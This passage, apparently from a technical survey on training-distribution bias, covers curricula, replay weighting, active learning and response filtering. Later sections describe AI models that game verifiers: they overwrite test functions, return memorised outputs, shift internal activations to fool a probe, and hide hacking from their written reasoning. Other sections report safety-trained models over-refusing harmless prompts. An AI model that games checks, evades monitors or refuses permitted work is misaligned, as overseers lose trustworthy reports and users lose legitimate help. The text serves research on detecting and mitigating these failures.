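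True regret on a solvable pass-or-fail task is also about 1 − p, so selectors based on regret can have this problem too. Jiang and colleagues tested one on a game in which an agent crosses up to eight rooms, kicking down locked doors on the way, and then eats either an apple or a banana. The agent cannot tell which fruit is correct. The apple is correct in 70% of levels and the banana in the other 30%, and the reward is 3 for a correct apple and 10 for a correct banana. Always choosing the banana gives an average reward of 3.0, against 2.1 for the apple, but the apple becomes the better choice once it is correct in more than 77% of levels.

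The researchers used robust PLR, which favours levels with high estimated regret. The share of apple levels in its curriculum varied widely during training, so the better fruit kept changing, and the agent never settled on the banana. After 200 million training steps, it did worse than an agent trained on random levels. That agent saw the right mix of fruit but had no curriculum to help it through the rooms, and its average return levelled off at about 1.0.

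### Naive grounding and SAMPLR

The simplest remedy is to take the hidden condition out of the selector's control. The selector still chooses the rooms, but the training system always samples which fruit is correct at the deployment frequencies. Jiang and colleagues call this *naive grounding*. It worked well in the fruit game, where the agent learned to solve levels with more rooms and to choose the banana whenever it reached the end.

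On the icy road, naive grounding has a cost. The car would meet ice in only 5% of training, which may be too little practice to learn how to handle a skid. The researchers therefore designed SAMPLR (sample-matched PLR), which lets the selector choose as much ice as it likes but trains the car on outcomes that match deployment. It works as follows:

1. The selector picks a level by its usual score, for example one with a lot of ice.
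2. At each step of the drive, the system calculates how likely each hidden condition is, given the history so far and the deployment frequencies.
3. It draws a condition from those probabilities and puts a second simulator in the same physical state as the first, with newly drawn ice on the road ahead.
4. The car chooses an action, and the second simulator returns the reward and the next state. The paper calls this a *fictitious transition*.
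5. The learning algorithm trains on the fictitious transition, and the selector uses it to score the level. The car carries on driving in the original level.

At the start of a road, the car's history contains no evidence of ice. Only 5% of the fictitious roads are icy, so driving fast earns 0.80 on average, even if half of the selected roads are icy. Once the car has skidded, its history contains evidence of ice. The second simulator then contains more ice too, and the car learns to drive on it.

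SAMPLR requires that developers can reset the simulator to any given state and that they know how common each hidden condition is at deployment. The paper suggests learning a model of the environment if they can't reset the simulator, and estimating the frequencies from samples if they don't know them. It proves that, when both requirements are met, the policy's decisions are close to the best available in every level, including rare ones, as long as the selector keeps finding the levels with the worst regret and the policy is close to optimal on them. "Best" here means best given the deployment frequencies and what the agent has observed so far.

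The main experiment used a racing game with invisible black ice, on which the car can neither accelerate nor brake. The share of icy track varied from level to level and averaged about 6% in the deployment mix. If a car has crossed ten sections and four were icy, SAMPLR's estimate of the icy share of the remaining track rises to 19%. The test, after five million training steps, used Formula 1 circuits that were longer and more complex than the training tracks. The table gives average returns and standard errors over ten runs.

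| Ice on the test tracks | Random levels | Robust PLR | PLR with naive grounding | SAMPLR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deployment mix | 581 ± 23 | 543 ± 21 | 618 ± 6 | 616 ± 6 |
| 20% | 332 ± 63 | 323 ± 60 | 363 ± 15 | 393 ± 13 |
| 40% | 95 ± 41 | 43 ± 38 | 75 ± 39 | 195 ± 11 |
| 60% | −76 ± 24 | −115 ± 12 | −79 ± 25 | −1 ± 17 |
| 80% | −131 ± 11 | −151 ± 6 | −139 ± 9 | −111 ± 7 |

The clearest evidence that the shift does harm is the performance gap, in the deployment mix, between robust PLR and PLR with naive grounding, because the two methods differ only in whether the selector controls the ice. SAMPLR does no better than naive grounding in that mix. Its advantage appears on unusually icy tracks, so its added complexity is worthwhile only if rare conditions matter a lot. SAMPLR also had a perfect second simulator and exact probabilities in these experiments, and it might do less well with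 estimates.

Robust PLR's selector showed the car less ice than random sampling did, the opposite of the pattern in the icy-road story. The researchers suggest this happened because estimated regret grows with the available returns, which are higher on dry tracks. A selector meant to favor difficult conditions may therefore under-sample the dangerous one, so developers have to measure the mix it produces.

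The same selection rule can also produce different training mixes for different models, as Obando-Ceron, Mayor and colleagues (2026) point out in *Training Stability under Adaptive Curricula*. They trained agents on simulated physics tasks using PLR. In the most complex setting, the selector kept giving high priority to levels that the agent rarely solved and that had low learnability. Limiting the size of the network's weights and changing how it predicts value improved the agent's performance under the same selection rule. A team that changes the model or optimizer should therefore measure the training mix again, even if the selector stays the same.

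### Importance weights and prioritized replay

Statisticians have an older remedy for a skewed sample, which is to weight each example by how under-represented it is:

weight = probability at deployment / probability in training

In the curriculum with 50% ice, an icy road gets a weight of 0.05/0.5 = 0.1 and a dry road gets 0.95/0.5 = 1.9. The weighted average for driving fast is 0.5 × 0.1 × (−3) + 0.5 × 1.9 × 1 = 0.80, the same as at deployment.

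Full weighting cancels the selector's effect on the expected update but not its effect on noise, which can get worse. Under learnability sampling, a task with a pass rate of 0.99 comes up 25 times less often than one with a pass rate of 0.5. Each draw of it would have to count 25 times as much, so a few rare groups could dominate an update. Weighting whole episodes also down-weights everything the car learns on icy roads, including how to recover from a skid. SAMPLR avoids this because it corrects only for information the car doesn't have at the time.

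Schaul, Quan and colleagues (2015), in *Prioritized Experience Replay*, used a partial version of these weights. Their agent stores *transitions*, each consisting of a state, an action, a reward and the next state. The selector scores each one by its *temporal-difference error* δ, the gap between the value the agent predicted and the reward plus the value it predicts for the next state. The chance of replaying transition i is:

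P(i) = pᵢ^α / Σₖ pₖ^α

Here pᵢ is a priority, not a pass rate. It is either |δᵢ| plus a small constant or 1 divided by the transition's rank. Setting α = 0 gives uniform sampling, and a larger α favours large errors more strongly. With N transitions in memory, the correction is:

wᵢ = (1 / (N × P(i)))^β

Setting β = 1 fully corrects the sampling, and β = 0 applies no correction. With priorities based directly on error size, the researchers used α = 0.6 and raised β steadily from 0.4 to 1 over training. At the start, a transition with ten times the error of another comes up about four times as often, but the weight reduces its relative influence to about 2.3 times what it would be under uniform sampling. By the end of training, the weight removes the extra influence completely.

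The researchers delayed full correction because they expected bias to matter most near the end of training, when the agent's predictions settle. On a few Atari games they also tried full correction from the start. The agent learned more slowly at first but was less likely to settle too early on a poor policy, and its final results were sometimes better. An early version of prioritized replay, added to a standard agent, improved the score on 41 of 49 games. That version used no importance weights and instead reduced α to zero over the run.

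Without correction, prioritized replay changes what the agent learns to predict. Fujimoto, Meger and Precup (2020), in *An Equivalence between Loss Functions and Non-Uniform Sampling in Experience Replay*, proved that sampling by priority has the same expected gradient as sampling uniformly with a different loss function. If the original loss is the squared error, the new one is proportional to:

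|δ|^(2 + α − αβ)

Suppose an action gives a reward of 10 with probability 0.1 and 0 otherwise, so its average reward is 1. Training with squared error and uniform sampling leads to a prediction of 1. With α = 1 and β = 0, the loss becomes the cubed error, and the prediction settles at 2.5. With Schaul and colleagues' starting values of α = 0.6 and β = 0.4, it would still settle too high, at about 1.66. The agent overvalues the action because it replays the surprising reward too often.

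Fujimoto and colleagues then tested how much of prioritization's benefit comes from this change of loss. They built a corrected form of prioritized replay and a second method that samples uniformly but has the same expected gradient. The two performed equally well on simulated robots, but the prioritized form did better on Atari, so the sampling itself also helped there.

Schaul and colleagues' weights correct replay towards a uniform draw from memory. If a selector has already put too many icy roads in that memory, the weights don't correct the excess. Matching deployment requires an estimate of the deployment frequencies, as SAMPLR does.

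### Active learning and the LURE estimator

Active learning usually sends hard or unusual examples to the human labeller, so the average loss on the labelled examples overestimates the loss on the whole pool. Farquhar, Gal and Rainforth (2021), in *On Statistical Bias in Active Learning*, derived weights that remove this bias. Their estimator, LURE (levelled unbiased risk estimator), multiplies the loss on the m-th labelled example by:

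v_m = 1 + (N − M)/(N − m) × (1/((N − m + 1) × q_m) − 1)

N is the size of the pool, M is the total number of examples labelled, and q_m is the probability that the selector would pick this example at step m. The formula differs from an ordinary importance weight because each labelled example leaves the pool, which changes the later choices. If the selector picks uniformly, or if it eventually labels the whole pool, every weight is 1. For the first of 10 labels from a pool of 100, a uniform draw has q = 0.01. An example five times as likely to be picked gets a weight of 0.27, and one a fifth as likely gets 4.6.

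The estimator is unbiased only if every remaining example has some chance of being selected. If the selector never picks a group of examples, their losses are missing from the estimate, and reweighting the other examples can't recover them. INTELLECT-3's rule of permanently removing solved prompts has this effect. Giving every task a small minimum sampling probability avoids it.

Removing the bias doesn't always produce a better model. Farquhar and colleagues found that training with LURE improved a linear regression but made neural networks for image recognition slightly worse or left them unchanged. They attribute this to a second bias. A flexible network overfits, which makes its training loss too low, while actively selecting hard examples makes that loss too high. The two errors partly cancel, so removing only one can make the total error worse.

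Murray, Allingham and colleagues (2021) tested this explanation in *Addressing Bias in Active Learning with Depth Uncertainty Networks... or Not*, using networks that adjust their own depth to the amount of data and therefore overfit less. On at least some of their datasets, the bias from active learning was much larger than the bias from overfitting, so LURE should have helped, but it made no difference to performance on new data. They suggest that the weights add variance, which cancels the benefit of removing the bias.

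Weights could still work on the icy road despite both results. Farquhar and colleagues note that in a large network each example mostly affects predictions for similar inputs. If hard and easy images look different, the network can fit both, and their relative weights matter little. If an icy road and a dry road look identical, the network must give both the same prediction, and the weights determine what it is. Weights are also useful for measurement. Farquhar and colleagues recommend LURE for evaluating a finished model on actively chosen test examples, where overfitting to those examples is no longer an issue.

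### Hidden intent and over-refusal

A language model often can't tell what the user intends, which is the condition that matters most for safety. The owner of a locked phone and a thief may ask how to open it in exactly the same words. Suppose a cautious partial answer earns 0.7, and a full answer earns 1 with an honest user and −3 with a dishonest one. These are the same rewards as in the icy road example. A curriculum in which half of these requests come from thieves would teach the model to be cautious with everyone, even if only 5% of real users are thieves. This is an inference from the driving case, but it suggests that developers could fix the ratio of harmful to harmless intent in truly ambiguous requests at their best estimate for deployment, and let the selector vary everything else.

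Experiments on *over-refusal* give some support to this idea. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) defines over-refusal as a safety-trained model's tendency to reject harmless prompts that superficially resemble harmful ones, such as "How to kill a python process". A careful reader can tell what that user wants, so by Jiang and colleagues' condition the training mix shouldn't change the best policy. But a model can still learn to react to the word "kill", in which case the difference between harmful and harmless prompts is effectively hidden from it.

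Gupta, Shah and Zhang (2026), in *Self-Mined Hardness for Safety Fine-Tuning*, show how large this effect can be. They started with 5,000 *jailbreaks*, prompts that use role play or similar framing to get a harmful request past a model's refusals. They had an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model answer each one 64 times and three judge models vote on whether each answer was harmful. They kept the 2,388 prompts that produced both harmful and harmless answers, then trained the model on either the hardest half of these or a random half, teaching it to imitate one of its own harmless answers to each prompt. Two further runs alternated the same jailbreaks with an equal number of harmless prompts written in the same style.

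| Training data | Jailbreaks that succeed | Refusals of harmless prompts in jailbreak style | Refusals of plain harmless prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 11.5% | 22.4% | 4.5% |
| Hardest half | 2.1% | 83.8% | 32.0% |
| Random half | 3.1% | 78.6% | 35.7% |
| Hardest half plus harmless look-alikes | 5.1% | 49.0% | 14.3% |
| Random half plus harmless look-alikes | 7.9% | 30.0% | 16.7% |

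Training only on jailbreaks made the model refuse about four fifths of the harmless look-alikes. The same amount of training on ordinary harmless prompts raised that figure only to 32.4%, so the jailbreaks caused most of the increase. Adding look-alikes at a ratio of one to one reversed much of the increase, but a few more attacks succeeded. In a model with 3 billion parameters, refusals of look-alikes similarly rose from 14.3% to 90.0% on the hardest half and fell to 66.2% with the mixture. The experiment compares only two ratios, and the mixed runs also had twice as many training prompts, so it doesn't show how refusals change as the ratio varies.

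The kind of harmless data matters as well. In *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (2026), models trained with a general collection of harmless instructions still showed strong over-refusal, while harmless prompts built around the words and phrases that trigger refusals gave a better balance. Bayes' rule suggests that refusal should depend on the share of harmful prompts among those that look alike to the model, and general instructions about cooking or grammar don't change that share. A developer who tracks only the overall ratio of harmful to harmless data could therefore miss the problem.

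The wording of the training answers also affects what the model learns to react to. In *Refuse without Refusal*, Kim and Kim (2026) split refusals into a stock statement and an explanation. They found that the stock statements made models rely on superficial cues. Training on the explanations alone reduced false refusals and kept the models about as safe.

Gupta and colleagues' results also separate the effect of the selector from the effect of the mix. Without look-alikes, choosing the hardest jailbreaks made little difference to refusals, because almost any set of jailbreaks raised them close to the maximum. With look-alikes in the mix, the 8-billion-parameter model refused 49% of harmless look-alikes when trained on the hardest half of the jailbreaks, compared with 30% when trained on a random half. The smaller model had a 14-point gap in the same direction. The two runs used the same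 pool, the same harmless prompts and the same amount of training, so the extra refusals come from selecting for difficulty. The researchers list only one random seed and scored the prompts once, before training. A selector that kept rescoring the prompts might do better, since harmless look-alikes would count as difficult once the model began refusing them, but only if the developers had put them in the pool.

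## When filtering responses acts as a reward

Gupta and colleagues selected the jailbreaks and also the harmless answers that the model learned to imitate. Their training had no reward function, but the choice of answers worked like one. The same thing happens whenever developers filter a model's responses and train on the ones they keep.

### The keep rule as a reward

Let π(y) be the probability that the model gives response y to a task, and let k(y) be 1 if the filter keeps that response and 0 if it drops it. To imitate a response, the learning algorithm moves the weights in the direction that raises its log-probability, ∇ log π(y). If the model wrote the responses itself, the expected update is:

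Σ π(y) k(y) ∇ log π(y) = Σ k(y) ∇π(y) = ∇ P(keep)

The first step works because ∇ log π(y) equals ∇π(y)/π(y). The last step works because P(keep), the chance that the filter keeps a random response, is the sum of k(y)π(y). The result is the plain policy gradient with the keep rule in place of the reward. Dropped responses contribute no gradient, but probabilities must sum to 1, so dropped responses lose whatever probability kept responses gain.

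If longer answers pass a correctness check more often, the model learns to write longer answers, even though nobody asked for them. If some wrong answers pass the check, the model learns to write more of those too.

The number of responses that developers keep per task can also change how much weight each task gets in training. If they keep every accepted response, training raises the average chance of acceptance over the pool. Gupta and colleagues instead kept one harmless answer per jailbreak, however rare such answers were. The expected update on each task is then ∇P(keep)/P(keep), the gradient of log P(keep). In the notation for task selectors, the weight is 1/p and the implied objective is log p. At the start of training, a jailbreak that drew one harmless answer in 64 attempts therefore had 32 times the weight of one that drew harmless answers half the time.

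### Training on a fixed set of kept responses

The derivation assumes that the model being trained also wrote the responses, which is often not the case. The instruction-following answers used to train Olmo 3, for example, came from another model. Even when a model writes its own training responses, after the first few updates it differs from the version that wrote them.

Qin and Springenberg (2025), in *Supervised Fine Tuning on Curated Data is Reinforcement Learning*, worked out what happens in this case. Call the model that wrote the responses the reference model. The argument has three steps:

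1. The reinforcement learning objective is the chance that the filter keeps a response from the current model. It can also be written as an average over the reference model's responses, if each kept response counts x times, where x is its probability under the current model divided by its probability under the reference model.
2. For any positive x, x is at least 1 + log x, and the two are equal at x = 1.
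3. Replacing x with 1 + log x turns the objective into the average log-probability of the kept responses, multiplied by a constant and with another constant added. That is what ordinary fine-tuning maximizes.

Fine-tuning on filtered data therefore maximizes a lower bound on the reinforcement learning objective. The bound is tight at the start and loosens as the model moves away from the reference model. When a response has become 10% more likely, the exact factor is 1.1 and the factor in the bound is 1.095. When it has become four times as likely, the exact factor is 4 and the factor in the bound is 2.39.

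Reinforcement learning gives the top score to any model whose responses always pass, whichever kind of acceptable response it produces. Fine-tuning on a fixed set also trains the model to reproduce the kept responses in the proportions in which they occur, so the model can pick up habits that the filter does nothing to favour. For example, if the reference model had a verbal habit in 30% of its responses, and the filter ignored the habit, a new model fine-tuned on the kept responses would learn to show it about 30% of the time.

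Qin and Springenberg suggest weighting each kept response by how its probability has changed since the reference model wrote it. This tightens the bound, but the weights add noise, so the method has to limit how extreme they become. It beat ordinary fine-tuning on the same data and reached 66.7% on AIME 2024. They also cover data scored for quality. If developers count each response once for every quality threshold it clears, the effect is the same as using a reward with several levels. Developers who duplicate their best examples in a dataset in effect raise the reward for them.

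### Repeated rounds of filtering

Many developers use the outputs of one model to train the next, so a slight bias in the filter can compound. Suppose a verbal habit appears in 5% of a model's responses, and the filter keeps 60% of responses with the habit and 50% of those without it. If each new model matches the kept responses exactly, the odds of the habit grow by a factor of 1.2 each round. The table shows how often the habit appears when every round trains only on kept responses, and when part of the data comes from the original source, where the habit stays at 5%.

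| Training data in each round | After 10 rounds | After 20 rounds | In the long run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kept responses only | 25% | 67% | 100% |
| 90% kept responses, 10% original data | 15% | 28% | 46% |
| Half kept responses, half original data | 6% | 6% | 6% |

No single round causes an alarming change. The first raises the habit's rate from 5% to 5.9%, an increase that a developer checking a few hundred responses would probably miss.

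Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences*, developed the general theory. Their example is image generation, where services such as Midjourney show a user several images and the user picks one. The picked images end up in datasets that train later models. The paper assumes that a user picks image x out of K images with probability proportional to e^r(x), where r(x) measures how much people like it. If K is very large and the next model fits the picked images perfectly, its distribution is:

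p_next(x) ∝ p_now(x) × e^r(x)

After t rounds, the starting distribution has been multiplied by e^(t × r(x)). Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) maximizes a reward fitted to human preferences, minus β times a measure of drift from the starting model. Its best policy is the starting distribution multiplied by e^(r(x)/β), so t rounds of picking favourites are equivalent to RLHF with β = 1/t. Each further round weakens the penalty for drift. Developers who train on the images users pick may not know that they are optimizing a reward, since the users never write one down.

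With a small K, the pressure is milder but pushes in the same direction. If users choose among four images, for example, no image can become more than four times as likely in one round. Ferbach and colleagues prove that the average of e^r rises each round by at least an amount proportional to its variance, so the model gains most while its outputs differ a lot in reward. The variance eventually falls to zero, because the model ends up producing only the highest-reward outputs it could already produce at the start.

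Mixing in real data at every round keeps the model within a bounded distance of its best fit to those data, though the expected reward still ends up higher than in the real data. The paper's experiments on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, used a classifier's confidence as the reward, and the repeated filtering amplified the classifier's biases.

Later work has tested the assumptions behind these results. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Adversarially Curated Data* (2025) finds that when some picks are noisy or malicious, the expected reward may still reach its maximum, or it may oscillate and move away from it. *Curated Synthetic Data Doesn't Have to Collapse* shows that filtering by several different reward functions can reduce the loss of diversity without adding real data. *When and How Human Curation Backfires* extends the theory to models that train on each other's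 outputs, where human choices can stop helping alignment or even harm it. All of this is theory about idealized models that fit their data well, while the reward and data also change between versions of a production system.

### The goblin habit

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes a habit that spread in a similar way in production. It reports that ChatGPT's use of the word "goblin" rose by 175% after the launch of GPT-5.1, and its use of "gremlin" by 52%. The model was putting these creatures into its metaphors. The habit grew with GPT-5.4, and OpenAI looked for a cause.

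"Nerdy", one of the personalities that ChatGPT users could choose, accounted for 2.5% of all responses but 66.7% of goblin mentions. Its rate of mentions per response was about 78 times the rate elsewhere. OpenAI then examined the reward it had used to train this personality, comparing outputs that mentioned goblins or gremlins with outputs on the same task that didn't. The reward scored the outputs with these creatures higher in 76.2% of the datasets.

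OpenAI applied this reward only when the instructions asked for the Nerdy personality. But during training, mentions rose by nearly the same proportion in responses without that instruction as in responses with it. This is good evidence that the habit spread beyond the condition in which OpenAI rewarded it. The model uses the same weights in both conditions, so a change in one can easily carry over to the other.

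OpenAI proposes that a feedback loop made the problem worse. The reward favoured a playful style, and some of the rewarded examples contained creature words, so those words became more common in rollouts. OpenAI then used model-generated rollouts as fine-tuning data, and the next round of training strengthened the habit. A search of the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5 found many examples containing "goblin" and "gremlin", and the investigation also identified raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons as verbal tics. GPT-5.5 never launched with the Nerdy personality, yet it mentioned goblins and gremlins more often than GPT-5.4 did.

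The search shows that fine-tuning data could have carried the habit into the new model, but not how much of the increase the data caused. GPT-5.5 began training before OpenAI found the cause, so the reward itself may still have been influencing the model. OpenAI could separate the two explanations by fine-tuning two copies of the same model, one on the original data and one on the same data with the creature words edited out, but it reports no such comparison. It both removed the reward and filtered the training data, so a drop in mentions of goblins wouldn't reveal which change was responsible.

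If the reuse did matter, the filter need not have favoured goblins. By Qin and Springenberg's argument, a new model trained on old rollouts copies their habits in proportion to how often they appear, even when the filter ignores those habits. A filter that favoured goblins would strengthen the habit with each round. The Nerdy reward favoured creatures in 76.2% of the datasets. That figure doesn't measure how strong the preference was, but even a weak preference could have a large effect over many rounds.

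Filtering out creature words also determines which examples the model trains on, so it too acts as a reward. OpenAI found that most uses of "frog" were legitimate. A filter that dropped every example containing the word would have taught the model to avoid it even in answers about amphibians.

### Screening and penalties in one group

Before each reinforcement learning update, developers can run a *monitor*, a classifier that checks rollouts for unwanted behaviour such as reward hacking. They can then drop the flagged rollouts from the update (*screening*) or keep them and lower their reward (a *penalty*).

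Suppose a group of eight rollouts on one coding task contains three hacks that fool the verifier and earn a reward of 1, two honest solutions that also earn 1, and three failures that earn 0. The table gives the GRPO advantages for each type of rollout if the monitor catches all three hacks. It leaves out the division by the standard deviation, which wouldn't change the signs.

| Rollout | No monitor | Screening | Hacks earn 0 | Hacks earn −1 |
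|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hack (three) | +0.375 | 0 | −0.25 | −0.875 |
| Honest pass (two) | +0.375 | +0.6 | +0.75 | +1.125 |
| Failure (three) | −0.625 | −0.4 | −0.25 | +0.125 |

Without a monitor, training reinforces hacks and honest solutions equally. Screening averages the reward over only the five remaining rollouts, which gives 0.4, and assigns the hacks no advantage, so training never directly discourages them. A reward of −1 strongly discourages hacks, but it also lowers the group average to −0.125, so failures count as better than average and training reinforces wrong answers. Cancelling the reward avoids this side effect by treating a hack like any other failure.

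The penalties also differ on tasks that the model can't solve honestly. If a group contains four hacks and four failures, screening out the hacks and giving them a reward of 0 both leave every rollout with an advantage of 0. Giving the hacks a reward of −1 lowers their advantage to −0.5, but it also raises the failures' advantage to +0.5.

Screening differs from fine-tuning on kept responses, even if both use the same filter. For any response that the filter keeps, the gradient splits into two parts:

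∇ log π(y) = ∇ log π(y | keep) + ∇ log P(keep)

Fine-tuning gives all kept responses the same positive weight, so their pushes on P(keep) add up and the model learns to get past the filter. Screening instead weights them by their advantages, which always sum to zero. In the example, two rollouts at +0.6 cancel three at −0.4. The push on P(keep) therefore disappears, whatever the size of the group. The remaining push is towards a higher success rate among the rollouts that the monitor doesn't flag, which is the implied objective of screening.

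Screening therefore doesn't directly reward the model for getting past the monitor or directly discourage the behaviour that the monitor flags. Hacks that the monitor misses still count as successes, so training reinforces them. The same reasoning applies to filters unrelated to safety. INTELLECT-3 drops rollouts when the machine running their code fails. If the model's own code causes some of those failures, dropping the rollouts does nothing to make such code rarer.

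Developers have to drop flagged rollouts before they calculate the group average. Suppose a developer instead computes the advantages over all eight rollouts and only then removes the hacks. The honest passes keep advantages of +0.375 each and the failures keep −0.625 each, for a total of −1.125. The update now pushes P(keep) down, which raises the probability of flagged responses, so in this group the filter would favour the hacks it was meant to remove.

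### Screening in real training runs

Wong, Engels and Nanda compared screening with penalties in full training runs (*Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, 2026). They trained Qwen3-4B, an open language model with about four billion parameters, on 992 programming problems. Each run had 400 steps, and at each step the model attempted 16 problems 16 times each. The verifier gave 3 points to code that passed every test and 0.5 points to code that compiled.

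The tasks contained a loophole that let a response define its own version of the test function, which then replaced the real one. An honest solution earned just as much reward, and the researchers did not prompt the model to cheat. They repeated every setting with ten random seeds and counted a run as hacked if hacks outnumbered correct answers, or if the rate of correct answers fell below half the original model's rate. Without a monitor, all ten runs were hacked.

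In one experiment, the researchers screened responses with perfect labels, so no hack contributed to the reward gradient. Hacking still emerged in four of the ten seeds, which is surprising given that the filter made no mistakes.

This happened because the label covered only some of the responses that replaced the test function. A response counted as a hack only if it replaced the function and its solution failed the real tests. The filter therefore kept some responses that replaced the function but solved the problem correctly, and others that replaced it but failed even their own tests. In the group of eight above, suppose that the two passing solutions also replace the test function. After screening removes the three hacks, the two passing solutions each receive +0.6, which reinforces replacing the test function, the step that makes a hack possible. In one of the failed runs, such attempted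 hacks eventually made up most of the responses that screening left in.

A penalty has an advantage here because it makes the whole flagged response less likely, including the replaced test function. To address the problem, the researchers combined screening with a monitor that flags generously, so that it also catches many attempted hacks. But this removes honest responses too. When most of a group is removed, few rollouts remain to compare, and those are more likely to have identical rewards and therefore no gradient.

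Perfect labels are rarely available outside experiments, so Wong and colleagues also tested realistic monitors. One was an *activation probe*, a small classifier that reads the model's internal activations as the model processes a response. They trained the probe on examples of deception from other settings. When they used it for penalties, the model still hacked in most runs, and its internal representations shifted in a way that lowered the probe's scores. For the same responses, the probe's scores were on average 0.24 lower with the trained model's activations than with the original model's, on a scale from 0 to 1.

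With screening, the shift disappeared, but hacking still occurred because the probe missed some hacks from the start. Both results fit the implied objective, because screening removes the direct incentive that a penalty creates to lower the monitor's score, but leaves missed hacks with their full reward. Avoiding the shift may be very useful to a developer who wants to keep using probes to inspect the finished model, even if the hacking rate doesn't fall. Screening didn't help when the monitor was a language model judge.

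Two other environments gave mixed results. In one, the model answered patients' medical questions and got partial credit for agreeing with a patient's wrong suggestion. Combining screening with a lower probe threshold and easier questions cut hacking by 22.4 percentage points compared with no monitor, to the level of runs without the loophole, while performance fell by only 1.2 points. In the other, the model wrote short biographies and could earn more by inventing facts. The same approach cut hacking by only 9 points there, and screening did slightly worse than a penalty. The evidence that screening protects the probe is therefore stronger than the evidence that it stops hacking.

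### How strong to make the monitor

A penalty has to be large enough that hacking earns less than an honest attempt. Wong and colleagues' standard penalty was 3 points, which cancels the reward for a hack. With a simulated monitor that is right 90% of the time, a hack earns 0.8 points on average, because it keeps the 0.5 points for compiling and avoids the penalty one time in ten. An honest attempt earns about 1.25 points at the stage when hacking usually begins. With a much weaker penalty, a hack would earn more than that.

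The researchers varied the size of the penalty, how readily the monitor flagged a response, and whether the penalty grew with the monitor's score. They measured the monitor's strength as the average penalty divided by the rest of the reward during the first 20 steps. Stronger monitors had fewer hacked runs (correlation −0.65), while light or infrequent penalties didn't stop the hacking at all. But stronger monitors also caused more of the shift in internal representations, though the correlation between monitor strength and the change in probe scores was weaker (−0.24).

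The heaviest penalties caused another kind of failure. When the researchers doubled the penalty and made it proportional to the probe's score, 40% of runs collapsed into giving only wrong answers. This may be because a large enough penalty makes failures look better than average, as in the table for one group. Across the whole study, only 12 of 670 runs collapsed this way.

A low hacking rate doesn't guarantee that the monitor still works. In one run with a probe that flagged very readily, no hacking occurred, but the internal representations shifted throughout training. The share of known hacks that the probe caught fell from 89% before training to 48% afterwards, which the responses alone would not have revealed.

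A monitor's accuracy before training is also a poor predictor of its performance during training. Wong and colleagues simulated monitors that made random mistakes, and those with 70% or 90% accuracy did as well as or better than real monitors that were at least as accurate. Unlike random mistakes, a real monitor's mistakes follow patterns that training can exploit. Among several judge models with similar scores before training, the more capable ones generally held up better during it. In runs against one judge, its accuracy fell by 43%, and that of three judges not used in the training fell by 30% to 34%. A judge that developers hold back for validation is therefore not a fully independent check.

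These experiments used one small model and loopholes that the researchers had built and could label exactly. A larger model might find subtler hacks, and developers of a production system wouldn't know in advance which ones to look for. Even in this simple setting, no intervention removed the hacking without reducing performance.

*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run at Google in which a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally reached the model's written reasoning. According to figures from Google's safety report, quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), hacking-related terms fell by 61%, but the share of hacks that the reasoning didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a comparable run without the penalty on reasoning, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant.

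## How difficulty targeting interacts with flawed verifiers

In an adaptive system, a verifier's mistakes change both which rollouts earn reward and the pass rates that the selector uses to pick the next tasks. A *false positive*, meaning a wrong response that the verifier accepts, raises a task's pass rate just as a correct response does. The selector therefore can't distinguish, from the pass rate alone, a task that the model solves half the time from one where it exploits the verifier half the time.

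### A task the model can only pass by cheating

Suppose a coding task has a faulty test that no honest solution can pass, but the model can pass it by recognizing the test inputs and returning the expected outputs. The task's pass rate p is then its exploit rate, the share of rollouts that use this trick. The table shows how heavily a selector that samples by learnability, p(1 − p), samples the task as the exploit spreads. The last column compares it with a correctly tested but very hard task whose pass rate stays at 0.02.

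| Exploit rate | Weight p(1 − p) | Draws per draw of the honest hard task |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.05 |
| 0.02 | 0.020 | 1 |
| 0.1 | 0.090 | 4.6 |
| 0.5 | 0.250 | 12.8 |
| 0.9 | 0.090 | 4.6 |
| 0.99 | 0.010 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 |

At first the selector draws the exploitable task about 20 times less often than the honest one, which gives mild protection. The model can still learn the exploit through uniform draws, or from other tasks where the same trick works. After that, the selector draws the task more often as the exploit rate rises, until half the rollouts use the exploit and the task has top priority. Once every rollout succeeds through the exploit, the task's weight falls to zero and the selector stops targeting it.

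The model keeps the exploit after training on the task stops. *DAPO*'s filter would discard every later group from this task, and INTELLECT-3's rule would remove the task permanently. In both cases, the training logs show the task as solved. The implied objective has risen by 1/6, as it would have if the model had learned from scratch to solve a task with a sound verifier.

When an honest task and an exploitable task both have a pass rate of 0.02, the selector treats them identically, and what happens next depends on which one the model learns faster. *Is It Thinking or Cheating?* (2025) describes training runs where the loophole was a hint that revealed the answer. The researchers made the hint harder to use by replacing the answer with a calculation, such as 3×3+3 instead of 12. Extra steps slowed the model down, but the reward approached its maximum in every version. The paper proposes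 that a model hacks when the loophole is easier to find than the solution. The pass rate on a task with such a loophole would soon rise above 0.02 while the honest task's rate stayed there, so learnability sampling would shift practice from the honest task to the exploitable one.

Selectors that use the max-latest estimate of regret would react much sooner. If the exploit rate is 0.02, the first success raises the task's estimated regret from zero to about 0.98, so the task gets nearly top priority while the exploit is still rare.

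The *ZAYA1-8B Technical Report* (2026) describes a language model trained with an adaptive difficulty scheduler. When progress stalled, the developers could usually trace the plateau to prompts that were too easy, prompts that were effectively impossible, or flaws in the verifier or data that made a shortcut easier than genuine reasoning. A difficulty scheduler can address the first two causes but not the third, because a task that the model often passes by using a shortcut has an ordinary pass rate.

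### Wrong labels at every difficulty

Many training sets contain a lot of flawed tasks, and filtering by pass rate removes the wrong ones. *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) audited SWE-Gym, a collection of real software bugs in which hidden tests decide the reward. Two language models looked for errors in the tests, and the researchers counted an error only if they could reproduce it by running code. The audit covered false positives and *false negatives*, which are correct fixes that the tests reject, for example because a test calls a private helper function that the bug report never mentions.

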